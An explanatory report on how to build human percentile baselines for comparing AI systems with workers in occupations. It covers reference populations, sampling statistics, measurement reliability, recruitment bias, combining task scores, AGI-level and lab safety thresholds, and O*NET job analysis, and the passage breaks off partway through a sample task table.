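# Human percentile baselines for comparing AI with workers in real occupations

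## What it means to match a high-percentile worker

A human percentile baseline is a set of people's results on the same tasks that an AI system performs. It shows what share of those people the system outperforms. Schools and psychologists have long used such baselines to compare one person with others. AI researchers use them because a test score means little on its own. A system that gets 70% of a set of tax questions right may be better than most accountants or worse than all of them. A claim that the system performs like an accountant at the 90th percentile may settle the question, depending on details that most published claims leave out.

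### Three claims

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, contains the most explicit scale of this kind. It grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A system is "Competent" at a task if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. "Emerging" is the level below these, about equal to an unskilled person, and "Superhuman" is the level above them, better than everyone. To earn a grade as a general system, an AI must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most other things.

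On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI doesn't specify a percentile, but it still compares the system with human workers by using a job title and the time a skilled researcher would need.

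Shane Legg, who helped write "Levels of AGI", gave even odds in an interview that "minimal AGI" will exist by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). The term means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Under the test Legg proposes, the system must pass a broad suite of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

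Anyone who wanted to check one of these claims would need five pieces of information:

1. which people the system is up against;
2. which tasks it and they perform;
3. under what conditions they work;
4. how someone scores the results;
5. by what rule the scores combine into one standing.

None of the three claims supplies all five.

### Which people

A percentile rank is the share of a stated population, called the reference population, that a given score exceeds. A rank has no meaning without this population, because the same score can be excellent in one population and poor in another.

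DeepMind researchers have used two reference populations. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare AI's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use a broader population. They split cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to compare AI on each with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They chose this group because real-world situations call on knowledge that people mostly develop by adulthood and through schooling. Morris and Legg co-wrote both papers, so the difference reflects a change of purpose more than a disagreement, as the ten general faculties have no obvious group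 of "skilled" people to serve as a baseline.

For a claim about an occupation, it matters a great deal whether the percentile is measured among all adults or among workers in that occupation. Suppose that one adult in a hundred is an accountant, and that every accountant is better than every other adult at closing a company's books. The median accountant is then at the 99.5th percentile of adults. A system at the 90th percentile of adults outperforms no accountants, and one at the 99th only matches the weakest.

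Real skill levels overlap more than that. Suppose adults average 100 points on a test and accountants average 125, with bell-shaped scores in both groups and standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 15 and 10. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A score of 119 beats about 90% of adults but only about 27% of accountants. To beat 90% of accountants, a system needs about 138 points, which is more than over 99% of adults score.

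"Skilled adults" is a better fit for claims about work, but the term is ambiguous. For drawing, it could include everyone who draws or only people who draw for a living. Morris and colleagues depart from their own definition when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled illustrators, and "most" does not have to mean 90%. The rating may still be right, but their reason doesn't support it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member governments, has a similar problem with its ratings of AI on nine abilities, each with five levels. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists as a limitation that the scales compare AI sometimes with average and sometimes with expert human performance.

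A third definition uses no population. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They adapt tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and add up the points a system earns. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gets 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 57%. GPT-5's score means that it earned 57% of the available points, not that it outscored 57% of well-educated adults. Finding its percentile would require giving the same tests to a sample of those adults.

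Testing specialists call a test norm-referenced if it ranks people against each other, and criterion-referenced if it holds each person to a fixed standard, as a driving test does, so that in principle everyone can pass. Converting a fixed standard into a percentile requires counting how many members of the reference population meet it. If 95% of practising accountants pass some exam, a system that passes has shown only that it does better than the 5% who fail. OpenAI's "research intern" and Legg's suite of typical tasks are both fixed standards, so meeting them does not establish a percentile in any occupation until somebody measures how people working in it do on the same tasks.

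### Tasks, conditions, scores and the combining rule

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they propose no benchmark for their scale and leave open which tasks count towards generality, whether some should be compulsory, and what proportion a system must pass. OpenAI has many tasks, but they are ones its staff chose to hand to AI agents. People tend to delegate what they expect to go well, so these tasks probably make the agents look better than a fair sample of the job would. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases measured differ systematically from the cases the claim is about. OpenAI sorted the delegated work with a scheme modelled on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The scheme runs from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating the results. High-level planning made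 up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

The conditions in which a system is used can change its grade by a whole level. Morris and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 2 may be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the instructions that bring out its best work. On their scale, that is a fall from the 90th percentile to the 50th with no change in the system. The human baseline also depends on tools. Morris and colleagues point out that a driver without any modern safety aids is a poor yardstick for a self-driving car when the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to work with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

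A fair comparison also requires that the AI and the human workers receive similar amounts of help from other people. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The claim can still hold, since interns also get help and the definition allows for human direction, but OpenAI gives no success rates for human interns who received about as much help.

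To score the tasks, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether each had succeeded, left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Each step may be reasonable for a firm tracking its own progress from month to month. Estimating a percentile requires more, and two properties of the scores matter most.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. If a bookkeeping test has a reliability of 0.6, then 40% of the variation in accountants' scores comes from error, such as lenient graders, lucky questions or bad mornings, and some of the top scorers are there by chance. AI systems add another source of error. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times. These errors make a percentile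 uncertain, and statistical methods can estimate by how much.

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Even a perfectly reliable test can measure the wrong thing. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history quiz meant to measure memory, which measures search ability instead if the system can search the internet. The mismatch is larger when a general test is used to judge performance in a job. They also write that empirical work has yet to establish how their ten cognitive faculties relate to real-world performance, and that cognitive tests do not replace tests on the actual workflow. So even a 99th-percentile result on all ten would be weak evidence that an AI system matches a 99th-percentile accountant. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving specialised, economically valuable know-how out of their definition.

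Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures from a follow-up in November 2026. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They also completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). The average across these tasks therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind are included.

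Legg's rule is much stricter, since one confirmed weak point is enough to fail. Morris and colleagues ask for "most" tasks, and expect the eventual figure to be very high but probably not 100%. Burnell and colleagues give each of the ten faculties its own percentile, and describe a system above the median on every one as matching at least half of the human sample. This description understates how well the system compares with people. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Such abilities tend to go together, so the actual share is higher, but still well short of half.

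Employers ran into most of these difficulties long before AI, and the psychologists who study work have three established ways of dealing with them.

Job analysis, the systematic study of what a job consists of and how much each part matters, is the usual way to decide which tasks to test. Without it, a test tends to cover whatever was easiest to write questions about.

In a work-sample test, a person performs real or simulated parts of a job under standard conditions. For example, an accountant might reconcile a set of accounts that contains planted errors. Everyone gets the same task, so their results are easy to compare, but people who know they are being tested may work harder than usual.

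A performance appraisal is an employer's rating of how well a worker does the job, usually made by the worker's supervisor. It can cover months of real work, including the parts that no test measures, but it depends on one person's judgement.

### Comparisons with workers as safety thresholds

Loose wording in these claims matters more because developers use comparisons with human workers to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, not only for publicity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has a category for AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls. At the next level,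 "Critical", it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The "High" wording fills part of one blank by fixing the comparison to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, but it leaves the rest open. "Highly performant" could mean the 75th percentile or the 95th. "Mid-career" could describe research engineers in general or the ones OpenAI hires, who are presumably a much stronger group, and the accountants above show how much two such readings can differ. The more selective the group, the later a model will reach the threshold. Testing the model alone can't measure its impact on other people's work, because someone has to estimate what the researchers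 would have achieved without it. The wording also leaves unclear how a "research intern" that does a few days of a skilled researcher's work compares with a mid-career assistant.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a related complaint about the "Critical" level. OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, puts no number on "several months", and certifies the result itself. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The paper proposes halting development when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system is estimated to complete at a given success rate, here 50%. This threshold would be far easier to check, but someone would still have to decide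 whose working time counts.

A threshold can be defined without reference to workers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that designation. A model meets the standard if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. This standard is fixed, and it is probably easier to apply than a comparison with a good mid-career engineer.

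The self-improvement wording dates from version 2 of the framework (April 2025) and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, although OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra two weeks later.

The OECD offers its scales to policy makers partly to show which levels of AI performance may raise ethical or safety concerns. If a government tied a rule to one of those levels, it would be unclear whether the rule's threshold referred to the performance of average people or of experts.

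Pressure for such rules is growing within the industry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown when the company published its "research intern" announcement. On 1 December, an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), described a proposal from the company's leaders to limit how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as people's own capabilities grow. The leaders left the exact threshold open and suggested judging progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity involves no comparison with people, so other tests would have to provide one.

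## Estimating a percentile from a sample of people

Researchers can't test everyone in an occupation, so an AI system's percentile rank is always an estimate from a sample of workers. Its accuracy depends on how many workers took part, how researchers recruited them, how much luck affected their scores, and how the tasks are combined into one result. Fairly simple formulas account for most of these factors, but each relies on assumptions that a real study may not meet.

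Scores can tie, so a percentile formula needs a rule for counting ties. *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator* gives the standard formula, 100 × (m + 0.5k)/N, where N is the number of people in the sample, m is the number who scored lower, and k is the number who scored the same. Suppose that 40 of 100 accountants get full marks on an easy test, and so does the AI. The formula puts the AI at the 80th percentile, although it outscored only 60 accountants and none outscored it. An easy test can't distinguish between people at the top, however many of them take it. The calculations below assume no ties.

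### How many workers

Suppose researchers draw 12 accountants at random to estimate the occupation's 90th percentile. Each has a 90% chance of falling outside the top tenth, so the chance that none of them is in the top tenth is 0.9¹², or 28%. Reducing that chance below 5% requires at least 29 accountants (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%), and doing the same for the top hundredth requires 299.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on an AI's percentile when it outscores every worker in the sample. If its true percentile, written as a fraction, is p, it outscores a randomly drawn worker with probability p, and all n workers in the sample with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.78 for 12 workers. Beating all 12 therefore gives a 95% lower bound at the 78th percentile, well short of the 90th.

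| Workers drawn at random | Chance that none is in the top tenth | Chance that none is in the top hundredth | 95% lower bound for an AI that beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 55th percentile |
| 12 | 28% | 89% | 78th |
| 29 | 4.7% | 75% | 90th |
| 59 | 0.2% | 55% | 95th |
| 299 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 99th |

Engineers know this as Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) applies it to nuclear sites, where conclusions about a whole wall may have to rest on a few measurements. The formula is 1 − γⁿ ≥ β, where n is the sample size, γ is the share of the population that lies below the sample's highest value, and β is the confidence. It holds for any distribution, as long as the draws are random and independent.

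A sample of 29 workers is the minimum for showing with 95% confidence that an AI is above the 90th percentile, and it is enough only if the AI beats all of them. A system that is truly at the 95th percentile would do so in only 23% of studies (0.95²⁹). Allowing one loss raises the minimum to 46 workers. With 100 workers, the AI must beat at least 96. A system at the 95th percentile would do that only 44% of the time, so even a study of this size would often fail to confirm a true claim.

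Burnell and colleagues considered asking an AI to match the best person in the human sample on each of their ten cognitive faculties. They called this a somewhat stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This is true of the maximum score, but Wilks' formula directly gives a bound on its percentile, which depends heavily on how many people took part. The best of 12 randomly drawn workers is on average at the 92nd percentile (12/13), so beating that person is a weaker result than reaching the 99th.

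The textbook 95% interval is the observed share of people the AI beats, p, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the sample size. If an AI beats 90 out of 100 accountants, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. In small samples this method can give absurd results. An AI that beats 11 out of 12 accountants gets an upper limit of 107%. One that beats all 12 gets an interval of zero width at 100%, even though there is usually some accountant who would beat it.

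The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model outscores 90 of 100 workers, the 95% Wilson interval for its percentile runs from 82.6 to 94.5. If it outscores 12 of 12, the interval runs from 76 to 100. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for calculating intervals on simulated AI models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Their data were counts of questions a model answers correctly, which have the same form as counts of workers a model outscores.

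The precision of a percentile estimate depends on whether the sampled workers are independent, as well as on how many there are. Accountants at one firm share training, software and habits, so a hundred accountants from five firms provide less information than a hundred from a hundred firms. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of people sampled per firm and c is the correlation between colleagues' results. With 20 people per firm and a correlation of only 0.1, the hundred accountants provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

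### Assuming a bell curve

Professionals' time is expensive, and one way to estimate a percentile from only a few people is to assume that scores in the population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, did this with a detective board game. Five computer science undergraduates at University College London and a range of AI models read 11 cases, clue by clue, and answered questions as they went. The students' overall scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a bell curve to these scores, which put GPT-5's score of 2.10 at the 98th percentile.

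Other methods give much lower figures from the same six numbers:

| Method | Assumes a bell curve? | GPT-5's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Leelawat and Griffin's estimate | Yes | 98 |
| Leelawat and Griffin's 95% interval | Yes | 86 to 100 |
| Crawford–Howell estimate | Yes | 92 |
| 95% lower bound, k-factor method | Yes | 71 |
| 95% lower bound, Wilks' formula | No | 55 |

The 98th percentile estimate assumes that the whole population has the same average and spread as the five students. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one unusual patient with a few healthy people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who experiences words as tastes, explains that this assumption overstates how unusual the individual is when the comparison group has fewer than 50 people. Its remedy is a modified t-test by Crawford and Howell, which divides the gap between the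 individual and the group average by s√(1 + 1/n), where s is the group's standard deviation and n is its size. The result is converted to a percentile using the t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. For GPT-5, the gap is 0.67 and s is 0.35, which gives t = 1.74 and the 92nd percentile.

That is a best guess, and a cautious bound is even lower, at the 71st percentile. This bound comes from the k-factor method, which Blatman and colleagues also describe and which allows for error in both the average and the spread.

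Leelawat and Griffin estimated their uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the data in hand, here the five students, the 37 questions and GPT-5's five runs. But redrawing from five students can never produce one who is better than all of them, and it often picks the same student several times, which makes people look more alike than they are. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. Even so, the interval for an older model, GPT-4.1, ran from the 0th percentile to the 91st, which leaves its position almost unknown. Five students are also too few to establish that GPT-5 belongs at the 98th percentile, though it may well belong there.

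The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is hardest to check in the tail, where it matters most. On a bell curve, two standard deviations above the average is the 97.7th percentile. If scores are skewed, with many modest performers and a long tail of outstanding ones, it can be the 95th (the figure for an exponential distribution). At three standard deviations, about one person in 740 scores higher on a bell curve, compared with one in 55 on the exponential distribution. Blatman and colleagues reject the assumption for small samples because nobody can verify it there, especially in the tail. Skew is common in practice. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, which compared patients with about 20 healthy people per group, found extreme distributions on some tasks because the healthy people scored near the ceiling. It warns that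 false findings become considerably more likely when samples with such distributions have 20 people or fewer.

### Luck in the scores

So far each worker's score has counted as their real level. The usual model splits the score into a true score, the average the worker would get over endless repetitions, and an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in workers' scores that comes from differences in their true scores.

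A long-used estimate of the reliability (r) of one supervisor's rating of a worker is 0.52, which means that about half the variation in ratings is error. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, a worker rated at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average rating. The best estimate of the worker's true score is 0.52 times that distance, or 0.67. True scores are also less spread out than ratings, with a standard deviation of √0.52, or 0.72, on the same scale. Dividing 0.67 by 0.72 puts the worker 0.92 standard deviations above average in true performance, at the 82nd percentile. Multiplying 1.28 by √r gives the same result in one step.

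This is regression to the mean. High scorers include more people who were lucky than unlucky, and the luck doesn't last. A worker rated at the 90th percentile has a 95% chance of truly being between the 33rd and 99th percentiles, and only a 30% chance of being in the top tenth. A baseline of "top performers" has the same weakness. If a study recruits accountants whom one supervisor rated in the top tenth, their average true performance is near the 90th percentile, whereas with perfect ratings it would be near the 96th.

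AI systems need different treatment because researchers can run them many times and average the results. Averaging removes most of the luck from the AI's score, but the workers' scores still contain luck, which spreads them out and moves the AI's percentile towards the middle. For example, an AI whose average performance is better than that of 90% of workers beats only 82% of them when ranked against single scores with a reliability of 0.52, because some weaker workers were lucky and scored above it. An AI that belongs at the 10th percentile would rise to the 18th, because some stronger workers were unlucky and scored below it.

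The correction therefore moves an averaged AI's score away from the human average, but moves a worker's score toward it. If the average of many AI runs beats 90% of single human scores, dividing its z-score of 1.28 by √0.52 gives 1.78, which is the 96th percentile of true performance. A worker with the same score would have an expected true standing at the 82nd percentile. The worker's score is shrunk because the worker comes from a population in which extreme true scores are rare. An AI doesn't come from that population, so there is no reason to expect it to be near the human average.

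Whether to correct for luck depends on the question. A client who will get one piece of work, from either one accountant or one run of an AI, should compare single runs with single human scores, because luck will affect whichever piece of work they get. A win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work, is closer to this single-run comparison than to a percentile of true performance, and needs its own conversion.

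Giving each worker more tasks and averaging the scores makes the result more reliable. If one score has reliability r, the average of k equally reliable scores with independent errors has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four scores raises reliability from 0.52 to 0.81, and the AI that belongs at the 90th percentile then ranks at the 88th instead of the 82nd. Workers often can't repeat the same task, because they remember it. In the detective game, for instance, a player can attempt each case only once. Leelawat and Griffin ran GPT-5 five times and measured how much its score varied (a standard deviation of 0.08), but they had no equivalent figure for the students.

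An error margin should account for both chance in the individual's score and the small size of the comparison group. In *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018) argue that reports on people who take psychological tests should include the uncertainty from the comparison group's size. Such scores can affect whether someone in the United States is exempt from the death penalty because of an intellectual disability.

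### Recruits who differ from the occupation

All the formulas above require a random sample of the occupation, which studies of volunteers seldom have. If the volunteers are weaker than the occupation as a whole, the percentile estimate will be biased, and recruiting more of them will make it more precise without removing the bias.

Suppose that scores in the occupation follow a bell curve, and that recruits' scores have the same distribution but average half a standard deviation lower. An AI that beats 90% of recruits is 1.28 standard deviations above their average but only 0.78 above the occupation's, which puts it at the 78th percentile of the occupation. If recruits instead average half a standard deviation higher, the same result puts it at the 96th. Researchers who don't know whether their recruits score above or below the occupation's average could therefore report "90th percentile"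 for a system anywhere between the 78th and 96th, even before accounting for sampling error.

*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) gives the general method, which is to find the score that beats a given share of the recruits and then the share of the population that falls below that score. A rank q among recruits becomes F(G⁻¹(q)), where G is the distribution of recruits' scores and F is that of the population. With a representative sample, it takes 29 people to have a 95% chance of including anyone from the occupation's top tenth. If recruits average half a standard deviation below the occupation, it takes 79, and if they average half a standard deviation above it, 13 are enough.

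McVittie and colleagues give the example of a Canadian study of dementia that screened for people who already had the condition, so those who survived longest were most likely to be included. When they simulated samples with this kind of bias, the standard formula gave too small a sample size in almost every case. Their corrected formulas work only if researchers know both distributions, or have a pilot study and know the form of the bias. Researchers who need a baseline usually don't know how scores are distributed in the occupation. They can instead look for something on record for both groups, such as licensing exam results, and show how the percentile changes under a range of plausible gaps between the groups.

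The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Paid studies may attract people who are short of work, or people who enjoy tests. Leelawat and Griffin's advertisement mentioned detective cases to draw motivated students, and the top scorer on each case earned double pay. Their volunteers may have been better at such puzzles than their classmates. If so, GPT-5's true percentile among those classmates would be higher than measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that people who lack time, tools or incentives produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. For full credit under the standard, developers must describe how they motivated the participants.

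Recruits can also be too similar, a problem psychologists call range restriction. Employers turn away weak applicants and dismiss some of those they hire, and the very best workers may be too busy to take part. If recruits have the same average as the occupation but only three-quarters of its spread, an AI that beats 90% of them is at the 83rd percentile of the occupation. If only weak workers are missing, the recruits' average is also higher than the occupation's. If it is half a standard deviation higher and the spread is still three-quarters of the occupation's, an AI that beats 90% of recruits is at the 93rd percentile of the occupation.

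Range restriction also weakens correlations. In a group of people who are all good at bookkeeping, differences in a bookkeeping test predict little about who does the job better. The standard correction bears the name of the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike. If r is the correlation in the restricted group, and u is the population's standard deviation on the test divided by the group's, the estimated correlation in the population is:

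ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.30 and u = 4/3, the corrected correlation is 0.39. The formula assumes that performance is linearly related to test score, that the test predicts performance equally well at every score, and that employers selected people on the test score itself. Employers more often select on interviews, degrees and experience, which requires other versions of the formula.

Thorndike's correction adjusts the correlation between test scores and job performance but does not change the percentile. It helps judge how far a test result carries over to the job. For a worker at the 90th percentile on the test, a correlation of 0.30 implies an expected standing at the 65th percentile in the job, and 0.39 implies the 69th. Neither figure can be applied to an AI, because the correlation describes people, and an AI may score very well on the test and still fail in ways that no accountant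 with those scores would.

Weighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. *A tutorial on automatic post-stratification and weighting in conventional and regression-based norming* calls a sample representative if its subgroups have the same proportions as in the reference population. Suppose half of all accountants are senior, but a study recruits 80 juniors and 20 seniors. The AI beats 76 of the juniors and 12 of the seniors, or 88% overall. Counting each group as half gives 77.5%. This estimate is less precise because 20 seniors now carry half the weight, so the sample of 100 gives about as much precision as 64 equally weighted accountants. Weighting also corrects only for the characteristics that researchers recorded, so the estimate will still be too high if the seniors who volunteer are weaker than other seniors.

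Readers can judge all this only if a study describes its sample. Psychological test manuals vary widely in how they describe theirs, according to *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025). The paper presents reporting guidelines drawn up with the help of 25 theorists and test developers.

### Combining the tasks

An AI's percentile on a whole job can differ from its percentiles on the job's tasks. An AI at the 90th percentile on each of ten tasks is well above the 90th percentile on their average. Few people are good at everything, so workers' averages vary less than their scores on single tasks, and the same lead over the typical worker puts the AI ahead of more of them.

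To calculate the result, first express each score as a z-score, its distance from the human average in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves jointly, the AI's z-score on the weighted total is:

Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between workers' scores on tasks i and j (1 when i and j are the same task). With k equally weighted tasks and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula reduces to the average z-score divided by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). For ten tasks correlated at 0.3, the divisor is 0.61. A system at the 90th percentile on each task has an average z-score of 1.28, and dividing by 0.61 gives 2.11, which is the 98th percentile. A system at the 78th percentile on each task would reach the 90th on the average.

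The system's percentile on the average score depends heavily on the correlation between workers' scores on different tasks. If the correlation is 0.6, a system at the 90th percentile on every task would be at the 95th on the average. If it is 1, every task ranks workers identically and the system would stay at the 90th. Researchers have to estimate the correlations from the human sample, and unreliable scores make tasks look less related than they are.

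An average also hides failures. Imagine a second AI that is at the 95th percentile on nine of the ten accounting tasks but at the 1st on the tenth, spotting signs of fraud. Its average z-score is 1.25, which again corresponds to the 98th percentile after dividing by 0.61. It therefore ranks about the same as an AI at the 90th percentile on every task, even though it misses fraud that nearly every accountant would catch.

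Giving fraud detection more weight helps a little. If it counts for 30% of the job and the other nine tasks share the rest equally, the uneven system falls to the 76th percentile. That is still high for a system that no client would want auditing a company unsupervised.

The alternative is to require a minimum on each essential task, with no credit for strengths elsewhere. If the minimum is the level that 90% of practising accountants reach, the uneven AI fails, whatever its average, and the even one passes. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that a system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real-world settings. They leave open how to combine tasks within each faculty, mentioning simple aggregation and statistical models that estimate ability from the pattern of results.

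The right rule depends on how people will use the system. If a firm can give the nine tasks to an AI and keep fraud detection for its staff, the AI's weakness at fraud detection does little harm, but the firm should then claim a percentile only for those nine tasks, not for the occupation. If the AI will do the whole job, using the minimum is safer.

But minimums can be too strict. Suppose each of ten tasks has a minimum that 90% of accountants reach. If scores on the tasks have correlations of 0.3, only about half of accountants would meet all ten minimums. If only three essential tasks had minimums, about three-quarters would meet them all. Measurement error makes this worse, because each added minimum is another chance to fail through bad luck. Someone who is good enough at all ten tasks and has a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only 60% of the time if the errors are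 independent. Shane Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI would exclude many people if examiners searched them for a single weak point as thoroughly as they would search an AI. A study that sets minimums should report what share of its human sample met them all.

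## Surveys of what a job consists of

Test designers need to know what people in an occupation do at work before they can weight the tasks in a combined score or decide which ones an AI must not fail. The results of this job analysis determine what goes into the test, so errors in the analysis carry over into the percentile. Recruiting more workers for the human baseline does not remove those errors.

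### How analysts study a job

The main tool is the task inventory, a list of short statements such as "prepare adjusting journal entries". Analysts send it to workers in the job, who mark the tasks they perform and rate each one, usually for importance, frequency, difficulty or time spent. Averaging the ratings gives a numerical profile of the job, which researchers can turn into weights for the tasks.

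Someone first has to write the statements, usually after interviewing and observing workers. Interviewers ask job holders and supervisors to describe a typical week. Observers can notice things that people forget to mention, such as interruptions and favours for colleagues, but they can't see much of a job that consists of thinking. Timing also affects what they see, since someone who shadows a tax accountant in July misses the filing season.

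In the critical-incident method, analysts collect many accounts of particular occasions when somebody did the job notably well or badly, including what led up to it, what the person did and what came of it. An accountant might describe a colleague who noticed that one supplier had billed twice under different names. Analysts then sort the accounts into types of behaviour. The results show little about how much of the job each type takes up, because people remember dramatic events better than routine ones. But the method directly targets the differences between good and bad workers, which a percentile depends on.

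Large organisations spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on job analysis, according to a 1988 estimate cited in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003). AI researchers mostly avoid this expense by using O*NET.

### How O*NET is built

O*NET applies the task inventory to the whole US economy. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe its structure in *Working with AI*, a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. It lists some 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations, with each task specific to one occupation. The tasks link to about 2,000 detailed work activities that different occupations can share. O*NET groups these into 332 intermediate activities, and those into 41 general ones. The more general activities make jobs easier to compare but leave out most of their content. For example, the general activity "Getting information"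 covers both a lawyer doing research and a mechanic reading a gauge.

The ratings come mainly from job holders. For most occupations, O*NET's staff draw a random sample of workplaces, favouring those likely to employ more people in the occupation, and then sample workers within them. If an occupation is small, new or hard to find, they survey experts instead. O*NET's *Supporting Statement B* defines an expert as someone with at least a year in the occupation, five years' experience as a job holder, trainer or supervisor, and some contact with it in the past six months.

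Respondents say whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and how often they do it. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. The rest are "supplemental".

O*NET updates its occupations in batches. Its 31.0 release, from 2026, has new task ratings for 205 occupations, between a fifth and a quarter of the total, and adds or revises "emerging tasks" for 49. The other occupations keep their older ratings. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) used a language model to score how much of each occupation is producing work and how much is judging it. Scores from the November 2021 and May 2026 databases correlated at 0.996. The correlation could mean that this balance hardly changed as generative AI spread through offices, or that the task descriptions have been slow to record the change.

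O*NET also describes the conditions of work, which matter for a fair comparison between people and AI. In September 2026, O*NET announced on its *What's New?* page that a future release will increase the number of these elements from 57 to 81, with additions including remote work, digital collaboration and electronic monitoring.

### From a task list to a sampling plan

O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, and Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) reproduces six of them. The example below treats these six as the whole job and assumes a study limited to 40 test tasks. The times and importance ratings are invented and stand in for the results of a survey of lawyers.

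| Task | Share of time | Importance | Time × importance | Test tasks | Test tasks by time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and review legal documents | 30% | 4 | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Advise clients | 20% | 5 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Interpret laws and rulings | 20% | 3 | 60 | 6 | 8 |
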